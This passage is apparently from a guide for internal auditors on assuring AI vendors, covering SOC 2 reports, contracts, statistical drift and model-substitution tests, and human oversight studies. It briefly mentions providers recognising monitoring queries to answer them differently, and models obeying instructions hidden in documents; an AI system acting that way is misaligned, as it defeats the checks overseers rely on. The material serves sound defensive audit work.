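A yearly task can easily fall outside a three-month window. When that happened with other controls, the accountant marked them as untested and wrote that staff had done the work in June. For the vendor review, the accountant recorded an exception instead, which suggests that the company had no recent review to show. Yet management states elsewhere in the same document that it reviews Azure's audit report every year.

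The accountant found no case in which an account was removed on time. Two cases are too few to estimate a rate, so the firm should ask how many people left during the year and how long each account stayed open. Management says in its replies that it fixed all three exceptions soon after the period ended, but the accountant didn't check the replies and gives no opinion on them.

Some controls never ran. The company reported no security incidents, so the accountant could not test its response to one, although the notes from a rehearsal were in order. For the claim that there were no incidents, the accountant relied on the company's own incident log and on asking management. An empty log can mean that nothing happened or that nobody noticed, and this examination does not include the previous section's methods for telling these apart.

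The most relevant control for an AI buyer is that the company tells customers about critical changes to the system. The auditor tested this control by inspecting the company's website, and it passed. The report doesn't define "critical", so the firm can't tell whether a new translation model would count.

The customer's duties are also unclear. According to the description, the design requires no controls at the customer, but according to management's signed statement, it depends on customers applying their own controls. Either way, the firm will have to manage its own users' accounts.

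None of this makes Verbum a bad product or the report a bad one. The failures appear in the report because an auditor tested the controls and recorded what went wrong, and a report with no exceptions might deserve more suspicion. But a manager who tells the board only that "the vendor has a SOC 2 report" conveys almost none of this.

### When the report itself is doubtful

An auditor who relies on a report should also know who produced it. Dozens of software companies now sell tools that gather evidence for SOC 2 examinations, and some refer their customers to accounting firms that sign large numbers of reports. In the Journal of Accountancy's *Promises of 'fast and easy' threaten SOC credibility*, Terry O'Brien, a member of the AICPA's working group on SOC 2, describes sets of reports that are identical except for the client's logo. The people quoted work for firms that compete with the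 cheap providers, but the AICPA has also acted on the problem. According to the Journal of Accountancy's *AICPA guides peer reviewers to address SOC 2 risks* (2026), the AICPA told accountants who review other firms' work that checking a single file is often not enough. If they see signs of trouble, they should pull several engagements, often about five, and look for identical risk assessments, sample sizes and tests.

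The most serious allegations concern Delve, a start-up that sells compliance software. In *Delve*, the anonymous author deepdelver (2026) accused the company of producing fake evidence and writing conclusions for accountants to approve. Mondaq's *The Delve Scandal*, a legal commentary, reports that Delve disputes parts of the claims. The commentary suggests that such practices are probably not the norm but acknowledges that nobody can tell how common they are.

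A firm with 20 vendors probably holds several reports from the same accounting firm, so it can run a small version of the AICPA's comparison. For example, the METR and OneMeta reports, both signed by Insight Assurance, describe vendor management in almost the same words. That is weak evidence of a problem, because each company's management is responsible for its own description and may have started from a common template. Identical test results would be much more worrying, but OneMeta's results include failures specific to that company.

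The auditor should also look at how the accountant tested each control. If most of the tests consist only of asking the vendor's management, the report adds little to the vendor's own claims.

### Management-system certificates and system cards

ISO/IEC 42001 is an international standard for how organisations manage AI. To earn a certificate, a company shows an outside certification body that it has an AI policy, assigns responsibility, assesses the risks and effects of its systems, audits itself and corrects the problems it finds. The certificate covers this management system, so a vendor can hold one while its model misreads the firm's refund rule every day, as long as the vendor has a process for setting targets and dealing with errors.

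The certificate is usually one page long, and the supporting documents are more useful. The auditor should ask for the scope, which may cover only one office or product, and for the statement of applicability, in which the vendor lists the standard's controls it uses and explains any it omits. The standard also requires the vendor to run internal audits, so the auditor can reasonably ask for a summary of the latest one and the corrections that followed. A vendor that has done these audits should be able to supply the summary quickly.

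A newer certification is meant to assess the AI itself more directly. Bramwell (2026), in *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification*, reported in October that the AICPA and the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company had launched a certification for AI systems and agents. The partners call it the first comprehensive, independent review of the business risk that these systems pose. Buyers have little experience with it yet, and should ask the same questions about its scope, dates and tests as they would about a SOC 2 report.

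A model card or system card is a document in which a developer describes a model, the tests it ran and the weaknesses it found. It is the vendor's own statement, even when it includes work by outsiders. In a submission published in the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*, OpenAI says it reports outside testers' findings in its system cards "where possible and relevant", and OpenAI decides what is relevant. Developers also choose what to leave out altogether. Stanford CRFM is a university research centre that scores developers on openness. Its *OpenAI Transparency Report* gave OpenAI no points on disclosure of its largest public sources of training data, but gave it credit for naming its web crawler.

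System cards are still worth reading, mainly for the weaknesses that developers disclose in them. A developer has no obvious reason to invent a flaw, so if the card describes the model following instructions hidden in documents, the firm should assume that its email agent might do the same. Favourable results deserve less weight. The auditor should also compare the model name on the card with the one in the agent's run records, because a product may run on an older or smaller model than the one named in its marketing.

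The same check on scope applies to a developer's audit report. OpenAI's *Trust Portal* offers a SOC 2 Type 2 report for its ChatGPT services, including the versions for businesses and universities. A firm that uses an OpenAI model through another company's software needs to find out whether the report covers that use.

### Contract terms that make testing possible

Certificates and reports show what someone else examined, and the firm can make its own checks only as far as the contract allows. The Cloud Security Alliance lists ten subjects that a service agreement should cover, including change management, logging, incidents, the right to audit, termination and moving to another supplier. It also calls for a review of agreements at least once a year.

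An auditor can confirm in an afternoon that the contract clauses exist, but that establishes only design effectiveness. To test operating effectiveness, the auditor looks for occasions when someone used each clause or should have used it.

| Contract term | What the clause should give the firm | Test of whether anyone uses it |
|---|---|---|
| Logs | An export of full records within a fixed time, including after the contract ends | Request one week's logs from six months ago, time the reply and match the records with the firm's own |
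| Model changes | Notice before each change, and time to test | List the change dates from the run records, then look for the notice and the retest that followed each one |
| Incidents | Notice within a set number of hours, with a definition of "incident" | Take the vendor's publicly known failures of the past year and find out when the firm heard of each, and from whom |
| Subcontractors | A current list, notice of additions and a right to object | Compare two years' lists and ask who reviewed each new name |
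| Audit | Access to the vendor's people, records or independent reports | Ask when the firm last used the right, and if it never has, send one specific question and record the answer |
| Exit | Return and deletion of data, and help with moving | Export the data and run a day's work without the vendor, then check that former vendors' accounts no longer work |

Suppose the agent's run records show three model changes during the year, and the vendor gave the 30 days' notice required by the contract each time. The firm did a proper retest after the first notice, but nobody opened the other two, which went to the mailbox of an employee who had left in March. The firm therefore ran two untested models even though the vendor had complied with the contract. It could prevent this at no cost by having the notices sent to a shared mailbox that two people check.

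The contract's definition of an incident should include wrong outputs and faults that the vendor repairs without the customer's help, like the Copilot logging gap that Microsoft chose not to announce. If the definition covers only stolen data, a vendor that discovered its agent had been quoting the wrong refund terms for a month would not have to tell the firm.

Of the rights in a vendor contract, the right to audit is the one that firms most easily obtain and never use. Most firms cannot fully inspect a large AI company, but the right is still useful if it gets them an answer to one specific question, such as "Which of your staff can read our customers' emails, and how many did so last quarter?" If the vendor takes four months to reply, the firm can expect little help from it in an emergency.

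### What the rules require

The IIA's Third-Party Topical Requirement, in force since September, covers vendor selection, contracting, onboarding, monitoring and offboarding. Auditors must assess the vendor list, whether the organisation verifies the reliability of what vendors tell it, and whether it re-evaluates them when an agreement changes. A firm that files a SOC 2 report without reading it would do badly on verification. The requirement also covers subcontractors further down the chain, in order of risk, where the contract allows subcontracting.

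The Institute of Internal Auditors' *Navigating Risk Using the Third-Party Topical Requirement* explains that the requirement doesn't oblige anyone to put vendors in the audit plan. A firm that ranks its AI vendors too low may therefore never apply it, which is another reason to test the list first.

The EU's AI Act puts duties on both vendors and their customers. Since 2 August 2025, developers of new general-purpose models have had to give technical documentation to companies that build those models into their own systems. The rules for high-risk systems start on the postponed dates in 2027 and 2028. They will require the provider and its component suppliers to agree in writing on the information and technical access that the provider needs. Deployers will have to follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system and report serious incidents. A deployer that puts its own name on a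 high-risk system, or substantially modifies it, will take on the provider's duties. Few of these high-risk rules give an ordinary business customer a right to inspect the vendor, so the customer still needs a contract that grants one.

Banks face stricter rules. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has applied to financial firms since January 2025. It requires them to keep a register of their contracts for IT services. Contracts for services that support a critical function must also include rights of access, inspection and audit, and an exit plan. As A&O Shearman's *Outsourcing on the rise* notes, DORA also lets supervisors oversee critical IT providers directly. In the United States, the three main federal bank regulators issued joint guidance in June 2023 that covers similar topics, from due diligence to termination. The guidance does not have the force of law, and it leaves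 each bank to match its effort to the risk.

Figures from the European Central Bank, which supervises the euro area's largest banks, suggest how far practice can lag behind such rules. ECB (2024) counted 29,022 outsourcing contracts for critical functions, of which 3,507 (12%) did not comply with the European Banking Authority's guidelines. Of those 3,507, banks had not audited 2,123 (61%) within three years and had not assessed the risk of 741 (21%). The ECB took this as a clear sign that the banks concerned were not giving the matter enough attention. The data predate DORA and come from registers that don't record why a contract fell short. The audit rates cover only the non-compliant contracts, so they don't show how often banks audit the rest. Even so, these banks are closely supervised and have legal departments and audit staff, and a firm with neither is unlikely to do better.

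### When the buyer is too small to negotiate

A firm with 80 employees usually cannot make a leading AI company rewrite its standard terms, as managers often point out when an auditor criticises a contract. But the firm has other ways to get some of the evidence that better terms would provide.

In a pooled audit, several customers of the same vendor agree on a scope, send one team and share the report. If 25 customers split a 50-day audit, each pays for two days. The European Banking Authority's 2019 outsourcing guidelines allowed banks to use pooled audits. They also allowed banks to use certificates and the vendor's own audit reports, but advised against relying solely on those over time for critical functions. The Cloud Security Alliance likewise tells auditors to confirm that AI customers don't depend only on their providers' audits. A pooled audit covers what the customers have in common,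 so each firm still has to check its own settings.

In a shared assessment, the vendor answers one standard questionnaire, such as the Cloud Security Alliance's CAIQ, and every customer reads the answers. This spares both sides hundreds of near-identical forms, but the answers are still only the vendor's claims unless someone has checked them.

Customers can also negotiate together. The 2023 US guidance suggested this for banks with little bargaining power. It also advised management to understand the risks a weak contract leaves and decide whether the bank can accept them. A trade association could negotiate for small firms in other industries.

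Some contract terms matter less if the firm has its own controls. It can log its requests to the model and the replies, so it depends less on the vendor's logs. If the vendor offers fixed model versions, the firm can choose one and change it on its own schedule. It can also keep the most sensitive data out of the system, or switch the feature off. The firm has the most leverage in the weeks before renewal, provided it has kept track of the date.

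If a vendor refuses an important contract term and the firm signs anyway, the auditor should check that the vendor file records the refusal, the firm's reason for going ahead and the name of the manager who accepted the risk.

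## What can a buyer test for itself when a vendor runs the AI?

A firm that had to accept a vendor's standard terms can still test the system by sending it questions and grading the answers. The main test is to rerun a fixed set of the firm's own cases at regular intervals. Suppose the email agent answers 368 of 400 old customer emails correctly in March (92%) and 348 of the same 400 in June (87%). The vendor may have changed the model, or the drop may be due to chance.

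Management should run the test. Internal audit should check that the runs took place, regrade a sample of the answers and find out what people did after each alarm.

### Building the set of cases

The cases should come from the firm's own mail, with real names and addresses replaced by invented ones. The firm might draw 300 at random from the past year and another 100 from the kinds of email where errors tend to be common, such as refund disputes. Someone who knows the orders writes down what a correct reply must contain before seeing any of the agent's answers. Each case also needs a frozen copy of the order file, because a customer's later return could change the right answer and make the agent seem to have got worse.

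The firm should send the cases through the same product that its staff use. In April 2026, Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traced weeks of complaints about its coding assistant to three changes in the product. The API, which other companies' software uses to call the model, was unaffected, so a customer who tested only the API would have missed the problems.

Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs get significantly worse*, recommend dropping test cases whose result is unlikely to change, because they add cost but no evidence of decline. Their method cut one public benchmark by almost half and kept most of the informative cases. An auditor should still keep any case where the firm needs to know about a single failure, such as one that tempts the agent to reveal another customer's address, even if the agent has passed it every week for two years.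 Such cases belong on a short separate list, where one failure starts an investigation. The pass rate on a trimmed set also no longer estimates the pass rate on real mail.

*When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) warns that repeatedly adjusting a system against the same test cases can produce one that does well only on those cases, and recommends adding new ones periodically. The firm could replace 40 cases each quarter and compare each run with earlier ones only on the cases they share.

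### Keeping the cases from the vendor

The vendor receives every test case the firm sends, so the test set cannot stay secret, but the firm can make the cases hard to tell apart from ordinary mail. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, point out that providers could recognise monitoring questions and keep their answers to those consistent while changing everything else. They expect the risk of damage to their reputation to deter providers from doing this. Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, designed a test without detectable patterns, for use against providers that reroute questions when they spot a test.

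The firm should send its cases from the usual account, spread them over the working day and vary the names and order numbers each time. Some providers, with no intent to deceive, store replies and reuse them for similar questions. Varying the details helps here too, because a reply stored in March would hide a change made in June.

The buyer should not share its test cases with the vendor's support staff. It can also hold back a random quarter of them from early test runs. If the agent later passes 92% of the cases it has already been sent but only 80% of the held-back ones, someone has probably tuned the system to the earlier cases.

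### Grading the answers

A program can check the facts in a reply, such as the order number, the refund amount and the recipient. People grade the rest, and they should see replies from both runs in shuffled order, without dates, so that what they have heard about the new model can't affect their marks. If the firm uses a language model as the grader, it should fix that model's version, because an update to the grader could look like a change in the agent. It should also compare the model's grades with a person's on about 50 replies.

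### Is a fall from 92% to 87% real?

The standard error of a pass rate is roughly how far it typically differs from the true rate by chance. For a pass rate p on n cases it is √(p(1 − p)/n), which gives 1.36 percentage points for March and 1.68 for June. The standard error of the difference between two independent runs is the square root of the sum of the squares of their standard errors, or 2.16 points. The fall of 5 points is about 2.3 standard errors. If the true rate had not changed, a fall at least that large would occur about 1% of the time.

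That calculation treats the two runs as if they had used different emails. Because the emails were the same, the firm can compare the results case by case.

| | Passed in June | Failed in June |
|---|---|---|
| Passed in March | 340 | 28 |
| Failed in March | 8 | 24 |

To decide whether the agent got worse, the buyer can set aside the 364 cases with the same result both times and look at the 36 that changed. If the agent is as good as before, each of the 36 was as likely to change for the better as for the worse. The chance that 28 or more of them would then change for the worse is about 0.06%, or one in 1,700. The fall is now 20/√36, or 3.3, standard errors. Kübler and colleagues at Amazon propose this test for language models. It is a one-sided version of one that the statistician Quinn McNemar published in 1947.

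Pairing removes much of the noise because most emails are easy or hard in both runs. It helps less when many results flip. If 76 cases had changed, 48 for the worse and 28 for the better, the fall would again be only 2.3 standard errors. The firm should run the set twice on the same day at the start and count the flips. If many results flip, it can run each case several times and compare the averages.

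### A year of weekly tests

Suppose the firm runs the set every week and investigates any result that would occur by chance less than 5% of the time. Even if the vendor never changes anything, the firm would have at least one false alarm in about 93% of years (1 − 0.95⁵², assuming the 52 tests are independent). After a few false alarms, staff will probably stop investigating.

The simplest remedy is to divide the 5% by 52 and investigate only results that chance would produce less than about 0.1% of the time. The paired result above (0.06%) would still trigger an alarm, but the unpaired one (1%) would not. With the same rate of flips, the stricter threshold would catch a real five-point fall in about 60% of weeks, compared with about 95% at the 5% threshold.

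A buyer needs a larger test set to detect a smaller fall in score. In its investigation of Claude Code, Anthropic found that one instruction to keep answers short, which had shown no problem in several weeks of internal testing, had lowered the score on one evaluation by 3%. The firm would need about 1,550 cases to have an 80% chance of detecting a three-point fall in a given week at the strict threshold.

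Another remedy is to add up evidence over time. *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (Leshin, Shah and colleagues, 2026) does this with statistics called e-values. In a simple version, the firm starts with a score of 1. For each changed case, it multiplies the score by 1.25 if the result got worse and by 0.75 if it got better. If the agent is as good as before, the expected score stays at 1, and the chance that it ever reaches 20 is at most 5%, however many weeks the test runs. Suppose 15 cases get worse and nine get better every week. Chance alone would produce a week at least that bad 15% of the time, so no single week would look alarming, but the score roughly doubles each week and passes 20 in the fourth. The 5% limit holds only if each week's comparison uses a fresh baseline run, so the firm should record enough of these runs at the start.

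*PRISM* (2026) describes a system for building customer-service chatbots. The system reruns its whole test suite every day and treats any case that used to pass and now fails as a sign of drift. This can reveal a bad change within 24 hours, but with the firm's email set it would also raise an alarm nearly every day, because a few results flip by chance.

Frequent testing does matter for faults that come and go. According to Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025), a bug introduced on 5 August 2025 sent 0.8% of requests for its Sonnet 4 model to the wrong servers, and in the worst hour, on 31 August, it affected 16%. Suppose half of the misrouted replies would fail the firm's test instead of the usual 8%. In early August, the pass rate would have dropped by about 0.3 points, or one case in 400. In the worst hour it would have dropped by almost seven points, but only a run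 during that hour would have shown it. The firm is more likely to test during such an hour if it runs 60 cases a day than if it runs 400 every Monday. Anthropic's own evaluations missed the problem, and the company began investigating because users complained.

### Is the service running the model it advertises?

The firm may also want to know whether it is getting the model it pays for. A provider can save money by serving a compressed version or a cheaper model under the same name.

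*Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) is an early study of whether commercial services run genuine copies of Llama, a family of models. Meta publishes Llama's weights, so anyone can run a genuine copy for comparison. In the main test, the genuine copy and a commercial service each continued the same 25 fragments of Wikipedia text, about ten times per fragment. The test then measured whether replies differed more between the two sources than within each one. In simulations with altered models, it detected the alteration a median of 77.4% of the time.

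In summer 2024, they applied the test to 31 endpoints (addresses to which programs send their requests) at nine providers, and 11 gave outputs that differed from those of Meta's published weights. Each audit cost less than $1. Some endpoints differed from the genuine model as much as two different models differ from each other. The statistical distance was only moderately related to accuracy on coding tasks, so a difference doesn't necessarily mean worse answers. The paper discloses that Percy Liang is a co-founder of Together AI, one of the providers that passed every test, and states that the providers saw no results before publication.

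The results were worse among unofficial resellers. In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) identified 17 services that resell access to models such as GPT-5 and Gemini without documenting how they get that access. They tested 24 endpoints at three of these services. Eleven failed an identity check, and three more gave answers that differed substantially from the official ones. On a set of medical questions, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 83.82% through Google's own service and about 37% through the resellers. Zhang and colleagues caution that their identity check is probabilistic and that a pass applies only to the period of the test. An unapproved AI tool that an employee found online might use a reseller like these.

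Identity tests can also wrongly flag a provider that serves the genuine model with a different default temperature (the setting that controls how random the replies are), a penalty on repeated words or a hidden instruction. *API-TAIL* (2026), by researchers at TokenRhythm Technologies, presents a test that allows for this. The auditor runs the advertised model locally and uses it to calculate how improbable each of the service's replies is. Differences in settings shift the improbability of all the replies together, so the program first cancels out any shared shift, then counts the replies that are still very improbable. Replies from a substitute model tend to stay very improbable after this correction.

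*API-TAIL* reports a false-alarm rate of no more than 6.9% on each of 26 honest endpoints. When a provider secretly sent 10% of requests to another model, its test, using 200 requests, detected this at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 set-ups. Under the same allowance for honest variation, two older tests, including the one by Gao and colleagues, never did. But in one set-up, which resembled ordinary use, *API-TAIL*'s test never detected substitution with the previous release of the same model.

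*AgentProv* (2026) proposes checking which model an agent runs on by comparing the tools it chooses to call in set situations, on the grounds that text is becoming a less reliable way to identify models. The method detected a difference in all 630 pairs of differing models that its developers tried.

These methods need a trustworthy copy of the model for comparison. If the developer is the model's only seller, the buyer can compare it only with the same service at an earlier date.

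### Changes that nobody announced

A buyer can now check very cheaply whether a service has changed. Chauvin and colleagues sent the single letter "x" every hour and recorded the probabilities that each model assigned to the next word. At the price of OpenAI's GPT-4.1, this costs about $0.14 a year, compared with $332 for asking 100 fixed questions every hour. They tracked 189 endpoints at ten providers for over four months and found 37 suspected changes, or 0.86 per endpoint per year. None were at OpenAI's 19 endpoints, and 34 affected models with published weights, where users might expect more stability.

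Nobody has confirmed most of these changes. When the researchers asked four of the providers, two did not reply and two declined to share details, though one of those two, Nebius AI, said it makes changes regularly. The method also requires the provider to reveal the probabilities, and only 23% of the endpoints the researchers could reach on a large marketplace did so.

Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026) removed that requirement in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*. They looked for short inputs where two next words are almost equally likely, so that even a slight change to the model affects which one it produces. They then sampled 53 endpoints daily for 23 days and found lasting changes at eight. One matches an announcement by Together AI, which in January redirected requests for a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model to a different model with 14 billion. A customer who hadn't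 read the provider's changelog would have kept sending requests to the old name.

Leshin and colleagues monitor a model by sending it about 800 short requests every few hours. In trials, they deliberately changed a model in five ways. The monitor flagged four of the changes at the next check but took 18 checks to flag the fifth, a small change in temperature. On live services, the same model was completely stable at its developer, Moonshot, in November 2025 but changed at almost every check at another host, DeepInfra. In December, a third host, Parasail, confirmed that an alert matched a hardware switch after a machine failed.

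An alert from any of these monitors shows only that something changed, and a new graphics chip can trigger one. Running the firm's own cases shows whether the change made the agent worse at its job. If the firm can reach the model directly, it makes sense to run a cheap monitor every hour and the 400 cases every week and after any alert. A firm that buys a packaged email product usually can't send the model a bare "x" and has to rely on its own cases.

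### Checking the vendor's notices

The auditor can also use the dated test results to check whether the vendor reports its changes and failures. The auditor compares the vendor's notices from the past year with the firm's test results, staff complaints and press reports, then follows up on any mismatches.

| Firm's test | Vendor's notice | What to check first |
|---|---|---|
| Fell | None | Whether the firm had changed its own instructions, documents or order system |
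| Fell | Covers those dates | When the notice arrived, and who read it |
| No change | Reports a problem | Whether the set contains the affected kind of case |
| No change | None, but users elsewhere complain | Whether the firm uses the affected product, and when it last ran the test |

The 2025 bugs at Anthropic make a good exercise, because the company published more than most vendors do. On 9 September, Anthropic's *Model output quality* (2025) reported that a bug had degraded some Sonnet 4 replies from 5 August to 4 September, and that the company had rolled out a fix. Customers therefore learned of the fault 35 days after it began. According to Anthropic's postmortem, published eight days later, the fix reached all of its own platform and Google's cloud by 16 September and Amazon's Bedrock by 18 September. The original notice did not list Bedrock among the affected services, so a firm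 that used Claude through Amazon could have wrongly concluded that the bug had not affected its requests. The bug never affected more than 0.18% of requests on Bedrock.

Press reports help to date a problem, but they need checking too. For the Claude Code changes, InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) counts six weeks of complaints, while LeadDev's *How Anthropic’s silence fueled a Claude Code trust crisis* (2026) describes seven weeks of silent degradation. About seven weeks passed between the first change, on 4 March, and the full explanation in late April, but Anthropic says it explained the first change in a message inside the product. An auditor who searched only the contract mailbox would have missed that message, and the manager responsible for the vendor might have missed it too.

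Chauvin argues in *Cheaply detecting changes in LLM APIs* that providers should disclose every change, including small ones, so that users can check their own work. A buyer could reasonably ask for this when renewing a contract, but will need someone to sort the notices if dozens of trivial ones arrive each month.

### Comparing the vendor's log with the firm's gateway

A gateway is a program through which the firm sends all its requests to the vendor, and it can keep a copy of each request and reply. The auditor asks the vendor for a week's log and checks that every entry in it appears in the gateway's records, and vice versa.

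Suppose the gateway recorded 9,600 requests and the vendor's export lists 9,710, of which 9,570 match. The 30 requests missing from the export are gaps in the vendor's log. The 140 that appear only in the export are more urgent, because they reached the vendor under the firm's account without passing through the gateway. Either an employee has bypassed the gateway or someone else has the firm's key. The auditor should also compare the text of the matched replies, because the vendor's product may filter or rewrite an answer after logging it.

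### Rehearsing a switch to another supplier

Vendors withdraw products and go out of business. Four of the 17 resellers that Zhang and colleagues identified had closed by the time they finished writing. Established companies also drop services. Anyscale retired some of the endpoints in Gao and colleagues' study within weeks of their test. If nobody has tried an exit plan, the control has been designed but not shown to work.

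The set of cases makes a rehearsal much easier, because the firm can give the same 400 emails to a second supplier and compare the two results for each email. Suppose the second supplier's model passes 340 cases (85%) on the first day, using instructions the firm wrote for the old model. After the firm spends two days rewriting them, the new model passes 362 (90.5%). Some of this rewriting is unavoidable. Anthropic says that each of its models behaves slightly differently, and that it began adjusting Claude Code a few weeks before releasing a new model.

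The cases test only the quality of the replies, so the firm should then rehearse the switch by handling one day's real mail with the second supplier, at low volume and with a reviewer checking every draft against the customer's file. The rehearsal might show that the key to the order database works only from the old vendor's address, that nobody has agreed data-protection terms with the new supplier, and that the only employee who knows how to redirect the mail is on leave. If the continuity plan allows two days for the switch and the rehearsal takes nine, the firm should report the nine days to the board. The firm can rehearse again after any major change to the agent, and should keep its account with the second supplier open between rehearsals.

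### What no outside test reaches

Outside tests work on what the vendor sends back, which leaves out most of what it does with the firm's data.

A buyer has no general way to find out what data a model was trained on, but it can run a limited test. It can put an invented fact, such as a product name that exists nowhere else, in a few messages and later ask new versions of the model about it. If the model repeats the name, the vendor has almost certainly trained on the buyer's data. If it doesn't, the buyer has learned very little, because models do not reproduce most of what they train on. The buyer's other evidence is the vendor's written commitment not to train on customer data and any independent examination of how the vendor keeps that data out of its training sets.

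A buyer cannot see when a vendor's staff access its conversations. Anthropic says that its privacy controls limit how and when engineers can see users' conversations, especially those that users have not reported as feedback, and that this slowed its investigation of the 2025 bugs. The explanation is plausible, since Anthropic was admitting a delay, but no buyer can check it. A Type 2 report that covers access controls, or a log of staff access to the firm's own account, would be better evidence. The firm can check what its own staff send to the vendor, since a reviewer who reports a bad draft through a feedback button may be sending a customer's email to the vendor's engineers.

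After the vendor deletes data, the firm can try to retrieve it through the product and the API. A failed attempt shows that customers can no longer reach the data, but copies may survive in backups or with the vendor's own suppliers. A deletion certificate is only a signed statement, though it gives the firm something to enforce. It is more useful if it names the systems and backups it covers and the date on which the last copy expires.

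Technical proof may eventually replace some of this trust. Cryptographic methods can prove that a particular model produced a particular answer, but only if the provider cooperates. Chauvin and colleagues report that one such method takes several minutes per proof for a fairly small language model. Special hardware can attest to which software it is running, and researchers have evaluated it as a way to verify a model's identity. But the buyer then has to trust the hardware's maker, and the attestation doesn't show who else has read the firm's emails.

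## How well do people catch an AI system's mistakes?

If 8% of the email agent's drafts are wrong, 320 of the quarter's 4,000 emails reach a reviewer with a mistake. Management told the board that a person approves every email, and the board probably took this to mean that reviewers catch most of those mistakes. Whether they do depends on how well people check a machine's work.

The best-known danger is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* distinguishes two forms. In an error of commission, a person follows wrong advice despite evidence against it. A reviewer at the firm might release a draft that promises the wrong refund even though the customer's file, open on the same screen, shows the right one. In an error of omission, a person fails to act because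 the machine raised no alarm, as when a reviewer overlooks a threat of legal action that the agent didn't flag.

Reviewers can also trust the AI too little. An override is a reviewer's decision to change or reject the AI's output, and a false override replaces a correct output with a wrong one.

### What the AI Act asks of human oversight

The European Commission's *Article 14* gives the current text of the AI Act's main rule on oversight, which requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The people assigned to oversight must be able to understand what the system can and cannot do, notice when it behaves abnormally, "remain aware" of automation bias, interpret the system's output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. For remote biometric identification, at least two competent people must separately confirm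 a match before the deployer acts on it, with some exceptions for policing and border control.

According to the European Commission's *Article 26*, Article 26(2) requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them. Like the Act's other high-risk rules, both articles apply from the postponed dates in 2027 and 2028.

Neither article sets a minimum catch rate, the share of the system's errors that reviewers detect and correct. An auditor could confirm that every reviewer has a valid training certificate and the authority to reject drafts, and still not know whether reviewers notice bad drafts.

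*Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal analysis, criticises the Act for making providers responsible for awareness of the bias while neglecting design and context as causes. The criticism is fair because a provider can put a warning in the manual, but the employer decides how many drafts each reviewer must clear in an hour.

### When is oversight effective?

In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) define oversight as effective if it makes harm from the system rarer or less severe. They describe three increasingly demanding levels.

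- Handover: people take over when the system fails or reaches the limit of its competence.
- Error detection: people recognise a wrong output and decide whether to override it.
- Synergy: people correct the wrong outputs and leave the right ones alone, to the point where people and AI together do better than either would alone.

The firm achieves handover if the agent stops when it can't find an order and an employee then writes the reply. For the other two levels, suppose reviewers correct 100 of the 320 wrong drafts but introduce errors into 30 correct ones. The firm then sends 250 wrong emails instead of 320, so the review reduces errors. If the same staff would have sent only 240 wrong emails by writing all 4,000 themselves, the firm has not reached synergy. It may reasonably accept ten extra wrong emails to save staff time, but the board should know it is doing so.

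The definition covers the severity of mistakes as well as their number. Reviewers who correct 100 spelling mistakes but miss an email that reveals another customer's address have done little to reduce harm.

### Recruiters and lenders with a biased adviser

Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, tested whether professionals would correct a discriminatory AI. They recruited 1,411 people from human resources and banking in Italy and Germany. Each participant chose one applicant to hire or lend to from each of 12 pairs. The applicants were real people who had earlier added up numbers against the clock or decided how much of a loan to repay. The professionals' pay depended on how well one of their chosen applicants had done.

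One group of professionals decided without AI advice. Another got advice from a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality, and a third got advice from a "generic" AI that used both and favoured men and Germans. The researchers told the third group that relying on the AI might lead them to discriminate.

The professionals followed the two AIs to the same extent. Those who decided alone favoured women. That preference disappeared with the fair AI, while the generic AI led to discrimination against women and Italian applicants. The warning and the human check together did not prevent either result.

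The researchers paid people for performance, not fairness, which may explain some of this. Most participants would have earned more by following either AI on every choice than they did by using their own judgement. But real employers set similar incentives, and in follow-up interviews, participants said they would put their company's interests ahead of their own view of fairness.

Although the AI's advice made their choices discriminatory, the same professionals ignored a lot of advice that would have earned them more money. Even when the AI graded one applicant two steps higher overall than the other, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, and they earned no more with an AI than without one. Gaudeul and colleagues therefore describe the behaviour as algorithm aversion, a reluctance to follow a machine's advice, rather than automation bias.

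### Teachers and an unfair mark

Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, made the error much easier to see. They showed 1,339 Greek teachers one piece of student work each, with a proposed mark of 5 out of 10. A checklist labelled each of the five answers right or wrong, so any teacher could work out that the fair mark was 8 in one version and 2 in the other. The researchers randomly assigned teachers to be told that either a colleague or an AI had proposed the 5. Each teacher then entered a mark.

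| Proposed mark | Average distance from the fair mark, "colleague" | Average distance from the fair mark, "AI" |
|---|---|---|
| Too harsh (fair mark 8) | 1.39 points | 1.59 points |
| Too generous (fair mark 2) | 1.94 points | 1.82 points |

When a mark was too harsh, teachers left more of the error in place if they thought the mark came from an AI. Goulas and colleagues estimate the increase at 22%, after adjusting for differences such as teachers' age, subject and region. The unadjusted difference between the two averages is 0.2 points, or 14%. When marks were too generous, believing they came from an AI made no statistically significant difference.

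For an audit, the size of the error that remained under both labels seems more important than the effect of the label. The proposed mark was three points off, and although the checklist revealed the answer, the teachers' own marks were still 1.4 to 1.9 points off on average. Teachers may take more care with their own pupils than they did in this online survey, where each teacher had one exercise and the reward was a €0.50 donation to charity. But they would also usually have less help, since real homework doesn't come with a checklist of its mistakes.

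Teachers who were younger, had postgraduate degrees or were confident with technology deferred more to the AI's harsh mark. The estimates for some of these groups overlap with those for other teachers, so a firm shouldn't choose its reviewers on this basis. But it has reason to test its keenest users as carefully as everyone else.

### Doctors and wrong advice

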